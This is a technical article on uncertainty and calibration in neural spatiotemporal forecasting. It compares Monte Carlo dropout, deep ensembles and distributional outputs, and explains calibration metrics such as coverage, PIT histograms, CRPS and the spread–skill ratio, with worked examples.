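# Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and direct distributional outputs: uncertainty and calibration in spatiotemporal forecasting

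## Forecasts over space and time, and three ways to attach uncertainty

Spatiotemporal forecasting predicts quantities that vary over space and time, such as temperature, rainfall, traffic speed, air pollution, river flow and new infections by region. Until recently, physical and statistical models produced most of these forecasts. Neural networks now produce many of them, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one such network, AIFS-ENS, operationally.

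A neural network can return a single number for each place and hour, called a point forecast, or a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values. A reservoir manager deciding whether to release water needs to know the chance of 80 mm of rain, which a point forecast of 30 mm does not provide. The probabilities also have to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and direct distributional outputs are three common ways to get such probabilities from a neural network. They start from different ideas of where the uncertainty comes from.

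### The task

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Spatiotemporal Forecasting*, an early benchmark of uncertainty methods for this kind of problem, use a notation that suits most later work too. At each time step $t$ there is a table $X_t$ with a row for each of $P$ places and a column for each of $D$ features. A second table $A$, of size $P \times P$, holds the proximity of every pair of places. The network $f$ maps the past to the next $H$ steps:

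$$f:\ (X_1,\dots,X_t;\,A)\ \longrightarrow\ (X_{t+1},\dots,X_{t+H};\,A)$$

$H$ is the forecasting horizon, and a forecast's lead time is how far ahead it predicts. In the traffic data of Wu and colleagues, the places are 207 road sensors in Los Angeles County, the quantity is vehicle speed, and the lead times range from 15 minutes to an hour. For the probabilistic version of the task, the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single output with either a distribution for each future step given the history or one joint distribution over the whole horizon.

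Weather and pollution maps usually sit on a regular grid, so a network can process them much like images. ConvLSTM is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from one time step to the next. It replaces the usual matrix multiplication with a small filter that slides over the map, so each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. A U-Net shrinks the map to a coarse version, then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry the fine detail across. Transformers compute learned weights between pairs of locations, which lets distant regions influence each other within a single layer.

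Road sensors and administrative regions do not form a grid, so they are usually represented as a graph, with places as nodes and links between related places. Graph recurrent networks such as DCRNN apply the ConvLSTM idea to a graph. In the simplest form, each node receives an average of its neighbours' values, weighted by the adjacency matrix $A$. The measure of nearness depends on the problem. Wu and colleagues used distance along the road network for traffic. For COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states, they used the average daily number of air passengers between each pair of states.

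Whether to represent data as a grid or a graph is partly the modeller's choice. Wu and colleagues interpolated air pollution readings from 35 monitoring stations in Beijing onto a grid of 21 by 31 cells so that a ConvLSTM could use them. Most of those 651 cells therefore hold estimates rather than measurements.

Another limitation of a sliding filter is that it applies the same rule everywhere. *Event-Aware Spatiotemporal Precipitation Forecasting with Geographic Context and Physics-Guided Regularization* (2026) distinguishes spatial dependence, where values at different places are associated, from spatial heterogeneity, where the relation between inputs and outcome changes from place to place. For example, the same air flow can bring rain to one side of a mountain range and none to the other. To handle heterogeneity, the paper gives the network a representation of geographic location alongside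 the local patterns.

### One shot or step by step

Some networks output all $H$ steps in one pass. They never take their own errors as input, but their horizon is fixed in advance. Most global weather networks instead forecast one short step and feed the output back in as the next input, a procedure called a rollout.

Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe FGN, a Google DeepMind weather model that works this way. The distribution over a whole trajectory becomes a product of one-step distributions, each conditional on the two states before it:

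$$p(X_{t+1},\dots,X_{t+H}\mid X_t,X_{t-1})=\prod_{h=1}^{H}p(X_{t+h}\mid X_{t+h-1},X_{t+h-2})$$

The model draws one sample of the weather six hours ahead, treats it as the true state, draws the next sample from there, and continues for 15 days, which takes 60 steps. Each step produces about 87 million numbers. Repeating the run gives another trajectory, and each trajectory is a member of the ensemble. If the model instead fed back the average of the possible next states, it would produce a single trajectory with no spread. That trajectory would also become increasingly blurred, because averaging several possible storm positions spreads the storm across all of them.

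Every step also adds some error to the input of the next, so the number of steps is a design decision. In December 2026, ECMWF announced experimental real-time forecasts up to six weeks ahead from an adaptation of AIFS-ENS. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the new model advances in 24-hour steps, compared with 6-hour steps in AIFS-ENS, so it reaches the sixth week in around 40 steps and accumulates less error.

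### Why an error bar for each place is not enough

Errors grow with lead time. In the Los Angeles data, the point-forecasting network of Wu and colleagues was off by an average of 2.38 miles per hour at 15 minutes, 2.73 at 30 minutes and 3.14 at an hour. An error bar of constant width would be too wide at the start or too narrow at the end. Errors do not grow indefinitely. ECMWF notes that most of the information in the initial state of the atmosphere is gone after about two weeks. By then, the range of a good forecast is not much narrower than the ordinary range of weather for the season.

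Forecast errors at neighbouring places also tend to be correlated. If a front arrives six hours later than predicted, the forecast is wrong across the whole region. Someone who wants the temperature in one town at one time needs only the marginal distribution, which is the distribution at a single place and time. But many users need forecasts of quantities that depend jointly on several places or times. A flood forecaster needs the total rain over a river catchment, and a lorry driver needs the time to cross twenty consecutive road segments.

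Suppose a catchment has 100 rain gauges and the forecast at each has a standard deviation of 10 mm. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the catchment average is only 1 mm, because highs and lows largely cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of gauges it is 7.1 mm, and with perfect correlation it stays at 10 mm. The marginal distribution at each gauge is the same in all three cases, so a forecaster who had every marginal exactly right but assumed independence could understate the uncertainty in the flood risk by a factor of seven or more.

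Besher and colleagues point out that using past data from neighbouring locations as input does not by itself capture how future errors depend on each other, and that scores computed one location at a time cannot distinguish independent outcomes from perfectly correlated ones. Alet and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a separate model for every location could achieve the best possible score at each and still miss all spatial correlation. The problem also arises outside forecasting. For this reason, *Simulation and evaluation of local daily temperature and precipitation series* (2025), which is about refining coarse past weather data to individual stations, tests models with no built-in link between stations against regional statistics. It gives total rainfall over a catchment as an example of what hydrologists want.

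### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source into aleatoric and epistemic, terms that mean "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge" (Bickford Smith et al., 2024, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*). Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or missing information that more training data of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, which arises because, with finite data, many networks fit the past about equally well but forecast different futures.

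Aleatoric uncertainty includes the effects of anything missing from a model's inputs, even if those effects are not inherently random. The weather states that FGN takes as input omit much of what the atmosphere is doing, and whatever they omit is effectively random for the model. Similarly, adding an accident feed to a traffic model that had no accident data removes some of its aleatoric uncertainty.

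Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined, following Kendall and Gal (2017), as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data", but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition does not hold in general. In Young's example, all the training data come from situation 0, where the outcomes are fair coin flips. In situation 1, the outcome equals a hidden bit that has no influence on anything in situation 0. A single observation from situation 1 would reveal the bit, but no amount of data from situation 0 would help a forecaster predict it. The forecaster's uncertainty is therefore a lack of knowledge that more data from the training situation cannot reduce. A river model trained on twenty years without a major flood is probably in a similar position.

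More broadly, Bickford Smith and colleagues object that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities and then treat those quantities as one. Their criticism seems fair, but the distinction still helps show what a given method leaves out, provided one states which quantity is being divided. In what follows, that quantity is variance.

### The three methods

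Dropout switches off random units of a network at each training step, originally to stop the network from memorising the data. Monte Carlo dropout also switches off random units at forecast time. One trained network runs many times on the same input, each time with different units switched off, and the outputs serve as samples.

A deep ensemble combines the forecasts of several networks, usually of the same design, each trained separately from a different random start. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of networks. Modellers hope that the forecasts will be similar where the data constrain the answer and differ where they do not.

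A network with a direct distributional output is trained to predict a distribution. It may output the mean and variance of a normal distribution, a set of quantiles, a probability for each of a series of bins, or samples generated from random input. A single network can estimate how much outcomes vary given what it has learned, but not how much an equally good network's predictions would differ from its own.

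Dropout and ensembles vary the model, while a direct output describes the scatter around one model's prediction. The approaches are easy to combine, and strong current systems do so. FGN uses four separately trained networks to represent epistemic uncertainty, and each takes random noise at every step to represent aleatoric uncertainty. Alet and colleagues drew 14 ensemble members from each network in their tests, for a total of 56.

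### Adding the two parts together

The law of total variance gives the rule for combining the parts. For a future value $Y$ and a model $m$ picked at random from the plausible ones,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid m)\big]}_{\text{within models}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid m]\big)}_{\text{between models}}$$

The first term is the average noise variance and stands for the aleatoric part; the second is the variance of the models' mean predictions and stands for the epistemic part. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) derives the version for networks that each output a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. With $M$ equally weighted networks and $\bar\mu$ the average of their means, it is

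$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

Suppose three networks forecast the speed at one road sensor. They predict 50, 54 and 58 km/h, and each gives a noise standard deviation of 4 km/h.

| Part | Calculation | Variance | Standard deviation (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between networks | (16 + 0 + 16) / 3 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Within networks | (16 + 16 + 16) / 3 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
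| Total | 10.7 + 16.0 | 26.7 | 5.2 |

The full standard deviation, 5.2 km/h, comes from adding the variances rather than the standard deviations. A method that reports only the disagreement between networks would give 3.3 km/h. Its usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean of 54, would run from about 47.6 to 60.4. If the three networks with their noise describe the road correctly, that interval contains the actual speed only about 78% of the time, while the interval from the full standard deviation, roughly 43.9 to 64.1, contains it about 95% of the time.

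Wu and colleagues, for example, simplified Monte Carlo dropout in their benchmark so that it captured only model uncertainty, and its intervals had no term for noise in the outcomes. When a comparison finds dropout overconfident, it is worth checking whether its intervals included the noise term.

The labels on the two terms may also be misleading. The 3.3 km/h measures how much these three networks disagree, which may differ from how much is unknown about the road. Young proves that, in two idealised training regimes, ensemble disagreement depends on the training procedure and not on the actual epistemic uncertainty. In one of these regimes, the disagreement shrinks to zero while epistemic uncertainty remains.

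Variance is also a coarse summary. If one network predicts free flow at 90 km/h and another predicts a jam at 20, the pooled mean is 55, a speed to which neither assigns high probability. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) states this limitation and pairs the variance split with one based on entropy, which reflects the shape of the whole distribution.

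The same law holds for joint events with covariance matrices in place of variances, so the total covariance is the average covariance within the models plus the covariance of their means. Many direct-output networks give a variance for each location but no covariances, so any correlation between places has to come from the covariance of the means. Suppose the example had a second sensor with the same three predictions and the same noise level. The standard deviation of the average speed over the two sensors would be 4.3 km/h if their noise were independent, and 5.2 km/h if it were shared because one accident slows traffic at both. Ignoring all correlation between the sensors would give 3.7 km/h.

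## How the calibration of a forecast is measured

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. If a model gives a 10% chance of more than 80 mm of rain and 90 mm falls, the model may be wrong, or the 10% case may have happened. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, so all the usual measures average over dates, places or both.

### Coverage

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. A central 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the predictive distribution, and over many forecasts it should contain about 90% of outcomes.

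A forecast's coverage can look right at one level even when the rest of its distribution is wrong. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) tested 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the Oregon–Washington border. A standard time-series model's 90% intervals contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%, so the middle of its distribution was too wide.

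A reliability diagram shows calibration at many coverage levels at once, with stated coverage on the horizontal axis and observed coverage on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident model's curve falls below it. For yes-or-no events, such as rain above 80 mm, the diagram plots how often the event happened against the forecast probability.

Useless forecasts can easily have the right coverage. For example, a forecaster who issued an extremely wide interval on nine days out of ten and a tiny one on the tenth would get about 90% coverage. Intervals can also have the right coverage when all the misses fall on one side. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that "calibration" refers to several different properties, and that a coverage guarantee is not directly linked to calibration of the whole distribution.

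### Histograms of where the outcomes fall

The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole predictive distribution to assess calibration. If the distribution has cumulative distribution function $F$ and the outcome is $x$, the PIT value is $F(x)$, the forecast probability of a value no higher than $x$. For example, if a traffic model gives a 30% chance of a speed of 50 km/h or less and the sensor then records 50 km/h, the PIT value is 0.3. For a calibrated model, the histogram of PIT values is flat, with a tenth of the values in each interval of width 0.1.

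The rank histogram is the equivalent for ensembles. The $M$ members, sorted from lowest to highest, leave $M+1$ slots where the outcome can fall, including one below all the members and one above them. If the outcome is statistically indistinguishable from the members, it is equally likely to fall in each slot.

The shape of either histogram suggests what is wrong:

- A U-shape usually means too little spread, because the outcome too often falls beyond nearly all the members.
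- A hump in the middle means too much spread.
- A slope means bias, with forecasts too high or too low on average.

A U-shape can also come from biases that change with the season. If a model's forecasts are too warm in winter and too cold in summer, outcomes collect at both ends of the histogram, even if the spread is right for each season's ordinary errors.

These histograms are harder to interpret statistically for weather maps and road networks. A map with 60,000 cells gives 60,000 PIT values a day, but one misplaced front can affect thousands of them together. Gneiting and colleagues note that such dependence often hinders formal tests for flatness. Forecasts several steps ahead also overlap in time, so even an ideal forecaster's PIT values can be correlated from one forecast to the next.

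### Small ensembles cover less than their nominal level

Counting ranks also shows that a small ensemble falls short of its stated coverage even when its members are perfect. If all $M+1$ slots are equally likely, the outcome falls below the $k$-th lowest member with probability $k/(M+1)$. Software commonly estimates the quantile at level $p$ by interpolating between the sorted members at position $(M-1)p+1$. The outcome therefore falls below that estimate with a probability of about

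$$\frac{(M-1)p+1}{M+1}$$

With 25 members, the 5% quantile is at position 2.2, a fifth of the way from the second-lowest member to the third. The outcome falls below it 2.2/26 of the time, or 8.5% instead of 5%. The same happens at the top. Subtracting the lower probability from the upper one gives the coverage of a central interval with nominal level $c$:

$$\text{coverage}\approx c\,\frac{M-1}{M+1}$$

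The formula is exact for a uniform distribution and close for bell-shaped ones.

| Members | Coverage of a nominal 90% interval from a perfect ensemble |
|---|---|
| 5 | 60% |
| 16 | 79% |
| 25 | 83% |
| 51 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

With 16 members, even the full range from lowest to highest covers only 15/17 of outcomes, or 88%. *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces* (2026) gives this calculation for its own 16-member ensemble and therefore uses coverage only to compare configurations. Another solution is to choose a level that matches the ensemble's size. *Probabilistic temperature forecasting with statistical calibration in Hungary* (2013) compared methods on 83.33% intervals, the coverage that the full range of 11 perfect members should have (10/12).

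*PathFM* (2026), which describes a model that generates sample trajectories for time series, directly measures the effect of ensemble size on coverage. Increasing the number of samples from 32 to 1,024 raised the coverage of the same model's 80% intervals by 4 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 points that the formula gives for a perfect model. With 512 samples, the 90% intervals of the larger version of the model covered 86.5% of outcomes. Ensemble size should account for less than half a point of this 3.5-point gap, so most of it probably comes from the model itself.

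This also applies to current weather models. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) interpolated quantiles from 25 ensemble members for one model and from 51 to 56 for two others. Their raw 90% intervals should therefore be judged against a coverage of about 83% for the first model and 87% for the others.

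Rare events need even larger ensembles. If an event has a true probability of 1%, an ensemble of 50 members drawn independently from the true distribution has a 61% chance of missing it.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

A flat histogram does not make a forecast useful. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, they drew a number $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution, to stand for the current state of the weather, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Four forecasters stated distributions for the outcome:

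| Forecaster | Stated distribution | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The true one, with mean $\mu$ and variance 1 | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | One of three wrong ones at random: mean 0.5 too high, mean 0.5 too low, or variance 1.69 | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | An equal mix of the true one and a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | The long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, every time | 90.7% | 4.65 |

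All four forecasters had nearly flat PIT histograms and close to 90% coverage, although only the ideal forecaster predicted the true distribution and the climatological forecaster ignored the current weather. The four differed in sharpness, which is how narrow the predictive distributions are. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, and this became the standard principle in the field.

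Calibration has to come before sharpness, since anyone can produce narrow intervals. A flat PIT histogram alone is too weak a calibration condition. Gneiting and colleagues constructed a forecaster with a flat histogram whose variance was on average smaller than the ideal forecaster's. They left the full principle as a conjecture, and Pal (2009) proved a weak form of it in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) supports the principle under a stronger condition called autocalibration, which requires that whenever a forecaster states a particular distribution, the outcomes follow it. Among autocalibrated forecasters, the sharpest has the lowest expected loss.

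### The mean interval score

Calibration and sharpness are two numbers, and ranking models takes one. For intervals, a common choice is the mean interval score (MIS). For a $(1-\rho)$ interval from $l$ to $u$ and outcomes $z_1,\dots,z_N$, it is

$$\text{MIS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[(u_i-l_i)+\frac{2}{\rho}(l_i-z_i)\mathbb 1\{z_i<l_i\}+\frac{2}{\rho}(z_i-u_i)\mathbb 1\{z_i>u_i\}\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and lower scores are better. For a 95% interval from 40 to 60 km/h, $\rho=0.05$ and $2/\rho=40$. If the actual speed is 55 km/h, the score is the interval's width, 20. If it is 63 km/h, which is 3 km/h above the interval, the score is 20 + 40 × 3 = 140.

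The factor $2/\rho$ gives the correct interval the best score. Raising the upper end by 1 km/h always adds 1 point to the score, but it removes about 40 points whenever the outcome is above the interval. Raising it therefore lowers the average score as long as outcomes exceed the upper end more than 1 time in 40, so the best upper end is the one that outcomes exceed 2.5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. Wu and colleagues proved that the interval with the lowest MIS is the correct one. They used the score in their benchmark partly because it needs only the two ends of the interval and not an explicit likelihood, which many deep networks do not provide.

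The mean interval score (MIS) evaluates only one interval level at a time. At the 95% level, a few large misses can dominate the average, so a reliable comparison needs many forecasts. The score is also in the units of the data, so wet regions count for much more than dry ones in an average over a rainfall map.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole distribution:

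$$\text{CRPS}(F,x)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(y)-\mathbb 1\{y\ge x\}\big)^2\,dy$$

For each threshold $y$, the forecast gives a probability $F(y)$ that the outcome will be at or below $y$. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the squared difference between $F(y)$ and what happened, recorded as 1 if the outcome was at or below $y$ and 0 if it was not, and integrates it over all thresholds. Lower scores are better.

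To see why honesty pays, consider one threshold. Suppose a forecaster believes that a river will stay below it with probability $p$ but states $q$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only if $q=p$. Since this holds at every threshold, a forecaster who believes $G$ and states $F$ expects an extra loss of $\int(F-G)^2\,dy$. The score is therefore proper, which means that stating the true distribution gives the best expected result. MIS is a proper score for intervals.

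Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss one that adds the squared error of the forecast mean to the stated variance. If the forecast mean is correct, the outcomes have variance $s^2$ and the forecaster states a variance of $\sigma^2$, the expected penalty is $s^2+\sigma^2$. The forecaster can therefore minimize the penalty by claiming certainty, with a stated variance of zero. They also warn that skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference such as climatology, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. However, for one well-known skill score, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

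The CRPS can also be written as

$$\text{CRPS}(F,x)=\mathbb E|X-x|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. For a point forecast the second term is zero, which leaves the absolute error. That makes it possible to compare a point forecast and a distribution on one scale.

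Suppose three members predict 50, 54 and 58 km/h and the actual speed is 60. Their average distance from the outcome is 6. The average distance between two members, over all nine ordered pairs, is 3.56. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, or 6 − 1.78 = 4.22. A point forecast of 54 would score 6.

Three of those nine pairs match a member with itself, which understates the spread. The CRPS of a perfect ensemble of $M$ members is therefore, on average, $1+1/M$ times that of its underlying distribution, which is 10% worse with 10 members and 2% worse with 50. The fair CRPS, which some models also use in training, corrects this by leaving out the self-pairs.

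The CRPS ranked the four forecasters in the simulation correctly, with scores of 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused one and 0.78 for the climatological one.

### The spread–skill ratio

For ensembles, researchers often report the spread–skill ratio, which compares how much the members differ from each other with how far their mean is from the outcome:

$$\text{spread–skill ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{average variance among members}}{\text{mean squared error of the ensemble mean}}}$$

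A reliable ensemble has a ratio close to 1, and an under-dispersed one has a lower ratio. The ratio depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. Let $e_i$ be the error of member $i$, and suppose all the errors have mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$ with each other. Two members differ by $e_i-e_j$, because the outcome cancels out, so the expected variance among members is

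$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E(e_i-e_j)^2=\sigma^2(1-r)$$

The error of the ensemble mean is the average of the $e_i$, and its expected square is

$$\sigma^2\Big(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\Big)$$

In a large ensemble the last part vanishes, which gives

$$\text{spread–skill ratio}\to\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

The ratio is 1 at $r=0.5$ and 0.5 at $r=0.8$. Even the members of a perfect ensemble have correlated errors, because each error combines the member's departure from the centre of the true distribution with the outcome's departure from it. The two departures have equal variance, and the outcome's departure is the same for all members, so exactly half of the error variance is shared.

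Any other error the members share also raises $r$. If each of many networks is typically off by 5 km/h and $r=0.8$, their mean is still off by 4.5 km/h, but their spread is only 2.2 km/h. The spread understates the error because the networks make the same mistakes, for example because none of them has the accident data. Noise in the outcome is also a shared error, so leaving out the noise term lowers the ratio of spread to error.

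The term $(1-r)/M$ matters in a small ensemble. At $r=0.5$ the ratio is $\sqrt{M/(M+1)}$, so five perfect members give 0.91. Many papers multiply the ratio by $\sqrt{(M+1)/M}$ to remove this effect, so it helps to check whether a published figure includes the correction.

### What a good average can hide

A global ratio of 1 can result when spread that is too small in some places offsets spread that is too large in others. Suppose that in the north of a country the typical temperature error is 4 degrees and the spread is 2, while in the south the error is 2 and the spread is 4. The average variance and the average squared error are both 10, so the overall ratio is 1. With normal distributions, the 90% intervals would cover 59% of outcomes in the north and 99.9% in the south. Miscalibration in different seasons or at different lead times can cancel in the same way. Average coverage has the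 same weakness. Asch and colleagues mapped coverage at every grid point and caution that global averages miss such regional differences.

A good CRPS does not imply correct coverage either, because the score is not very sensitive to spread. The table shows the average results for a normal forecast with the right mean but the wrong standard deviation.

| Stated standard deviation, relative to the true one | Coverage of 90% interval | Increase in CRPS | Increase in MIS at 90% |
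|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 8% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 3% | 16% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 97% | 2% | 9% |

A spread that is 30% too small worsens a model's CRPS by only 3%, so a model with a slightly more accurate mean can score better despite being seriously overconfident. The same error worsens the MIS by about six times as much.

A forecast's CRPS can improve while its calibration remains poor. *WeatherBench Probability* (Garg, Rasp and Thuerey, 2022), an early benchmark, tested Monte Carlo dropout on three-day forecasts of geopotential at 500 hPa, a standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern. Its CRPS was 20% lower than that of a point forecast, yet its spread–skill ratio was 0.40, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.86 by the formula above. More recently, *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable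 Interfaces* described a model that reconstructs the atmosphere over the United States from scattered measurements. Adding aircraft and surface-station data to weather-balloon data reduced the model's CRPS by about 10%, but its spread–skill ratios still ranged from 0.63 to 0.86.

The spread–skill ratio uses only variances, so it does not measure the shape of the distribution. It also confounds bias with spread, because a constant bias increases the error of the mean and lowers the ratio even if the spread is right. It therefore makes sense to report the ratio with a proper score and a histogram or reliability diagram, all broken down by region and lead time.

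### Scores for joint events

All the measures so far apply to one quantity at a time, so they do not test correlation between places. The rank histogram is not straightforward to extend to whole maps. The review *Forecasting* (2020) explains that points in several dimensions have no unique ordering, so there is no single way to rank an observed map among the forecast maps.

The energy score extends the CRPS to many quantities by replacing the absolute difference with the distance between vectors:

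$$\text{ES}(F,\mathbf x)=\mathbb E\lVert \mathbf X-\mathbf x\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert \mathbf X-\mathbf X'\rVert$$

The vector $\mathbf x$ can hold the outcomes at all places and times together. The energy score is proper, but Besher and colleagues note that it can be insensitive to wrong correlations. The variogram score targets these by comparing differences between pairs of places or times:

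$$\text{VS}(F,\mathbf x)=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\Big(|x_i-x_j|^{p}-\mathbb E|X_i-X_j|^{p}\Big)^2$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ can emphasise nearby pairs, and $p$ is often 0.5. The score works because values at two strongly correlated places are usually more similar than values at two independent places.

Suppose two rain gauges have normal errors with a true correlation of 0.5, and a forecast gets the distribution at each gauge exactly right but treats the gauges as independent. Its expected energy score is only about 1% worse than that of a correct forecast, while its variogram score with $p=0.5$ is about 20% worse. But the variogram score cannot detect a constant bias shared by all locations, because adding 10 mm everywhere leaves the differences between locations unchanged, so it is best to use the two scores together.

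A more direct approach is to compute the quantity the user needs from each member and evaluate the forecast of that quantity. *PathFM* applies the CRPS to a trajectory's sum, its maximum and the first time it crosses a threshold. Coverage can also be measured for such quantities, and is often more revealing. In the example with two gauges, a 90% interval for the total rain would contain the actual total 82% of the time. For the earlier catchment with 100 gauges, also with a correlation of 0.5 and a forecast that assumes independence, a 90% interval for the average rainfall would contain the actual average only about 18% of the time.

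## Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout is easy to add to a forecaster that already uses dropout, because it needs only one trained network and no change to the training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) supplied its theoretical basis in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. The method remains in use, and Besher and colleagues list traffic and rainfall applications from 2026. On its own, however, it often gives intervals that are far too narrow.

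### The algorithm

Let $p$ be the dropout rate, the probability of switching off a unit. At each training step the software draws a random mask, sets the masked units to zero and divides the outputs of the remaining units by $1-p$, which keeps the expected signal the same. An ordinary forecast then uses the whole network without a mask. MC dropout keeps the masks on:

1. Feed in the recent history and draw a mask.
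2. Run the network and record the output $\hat y_t$.
3. Repeat with new masks until there are $T$ outputs.
4. Use their mean $\bar y$ as the forecast, and compute the variance from

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-\bar y)^2$$

Here $1/\tau$ is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. It is the within-model part of the law of total variance, and the variance of the predictions across passes is the between-model part. The between-model part can be computed directly from the passes, but the noise variance has to be estimated separately, and many implementations leave it out.

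Gal and Ghahramani ran 1,000 passes to draw their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. Ten is rather few for estimating the spread. If the outputs are roughly normal, the standard deviation from ten passes has a sampling error of about 24%, compared with 7% from 100. The passes are independent, so they can run in parallel.

### The Bayesian argument

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights $\omega$, updates it with the training data to get a posterior, and averages the network's forecasts over that posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions $q(\omega)$, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

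Gal and Ghahramani chose a family that matches dropout. Each member has a fixed weight matrix $M$ for every layer, and a draw from it sets random columns of those matrices to zero, which is the same as switching off units. Finding the closest member means minimising

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int q(\omega)\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\omega)\,d\omega+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $p(\omega)$ is the prior. Three steps turn this into ordinary training:

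- With normal noise of variance $1/\tau$, the negative log-likelihood is the squared error times $\tau/2$, plus a constant.
- One random mask per example gives an unbiased estimate of each integral, and that is what dropout training already computes.
- The KL term is approximately a penalty on the squared weights, which is the weight decay that most modellers use anyway.

On this reading, a network trained with dropout and weight decay has already fitted an approximate posterior, and the random forward passes sample from it. Gal and Ghahramani prove this for an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a stack of random functions that each have jointly normal values at any set of inputs.

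Matching the penalty to the weight decay $\lambda$ also gives the noise term:

$$\frac1\tau=\frac{2N\lambda}{(1-p)\,l^2}$$

The prior length-scale $l$ expresses how quickly the function is expected to vary. The formula is awkward to use directly because doubling the training data while keeping $\lambda$ and $l$ fixed doubles the noise variance it gives, even though the outcomes are no noisier. Gal and Ghahramani instead searched for the $\tau$ that gave the best likelihood on held-out data.

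That tuned noise term probably accounts for much of their success on small tabular datasets. On the Boston house-price data, their dropout network reached an average log-likelihood of −2.46, where higher is better. With the dropout rate set to zero, it still reached −2.59, about level with the −2.57 of probabilistic backpropagation, a rival Bayesian method. Dropout helped, but most of the performance came from a single network with well-chosen noise, so an implementation that omits the $1/\tau$ term lacks the part that mattered most in this example.

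### What sets the spread

Take a single linear unit that adds up 100 contributions of 1, so its output without a mask is 100. With a dropout rate of 0.1, each contribution is 0 with probability 0.1 and 1/0.9 otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its variance is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}=0.111$$

The masks are independent, so the variance of the output is 0.111 × 100 = 11.1 and its standard deviation is 3.3. This calculation uses only the dropout rate and the weights, so the amount of training data can affect the result only through the weights.

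However, units with the same point forecast can have very different uncertainty, depending on their weights. Ten contributions of 10 give the same forecast of 100 with a standard deviation of 10.5, and 1,000 contributions of 0.1 give it with a standard deviation of 1.1.

Suppose the unit estimates a constant from readings with a noise standard deviation of 10. After $N$ readings, the constant's posterior standard deviation under a flat prior is $10/\sqrt N$, which is 1 after 100 readings and 0.1 after 10,000. The unit with 100 equal contributions gives about 3.3 in both cases, which matches the posterior only at around nine readings. This spread is also much too small for predicting the next reading, which will typically differ from the constant by about 10.

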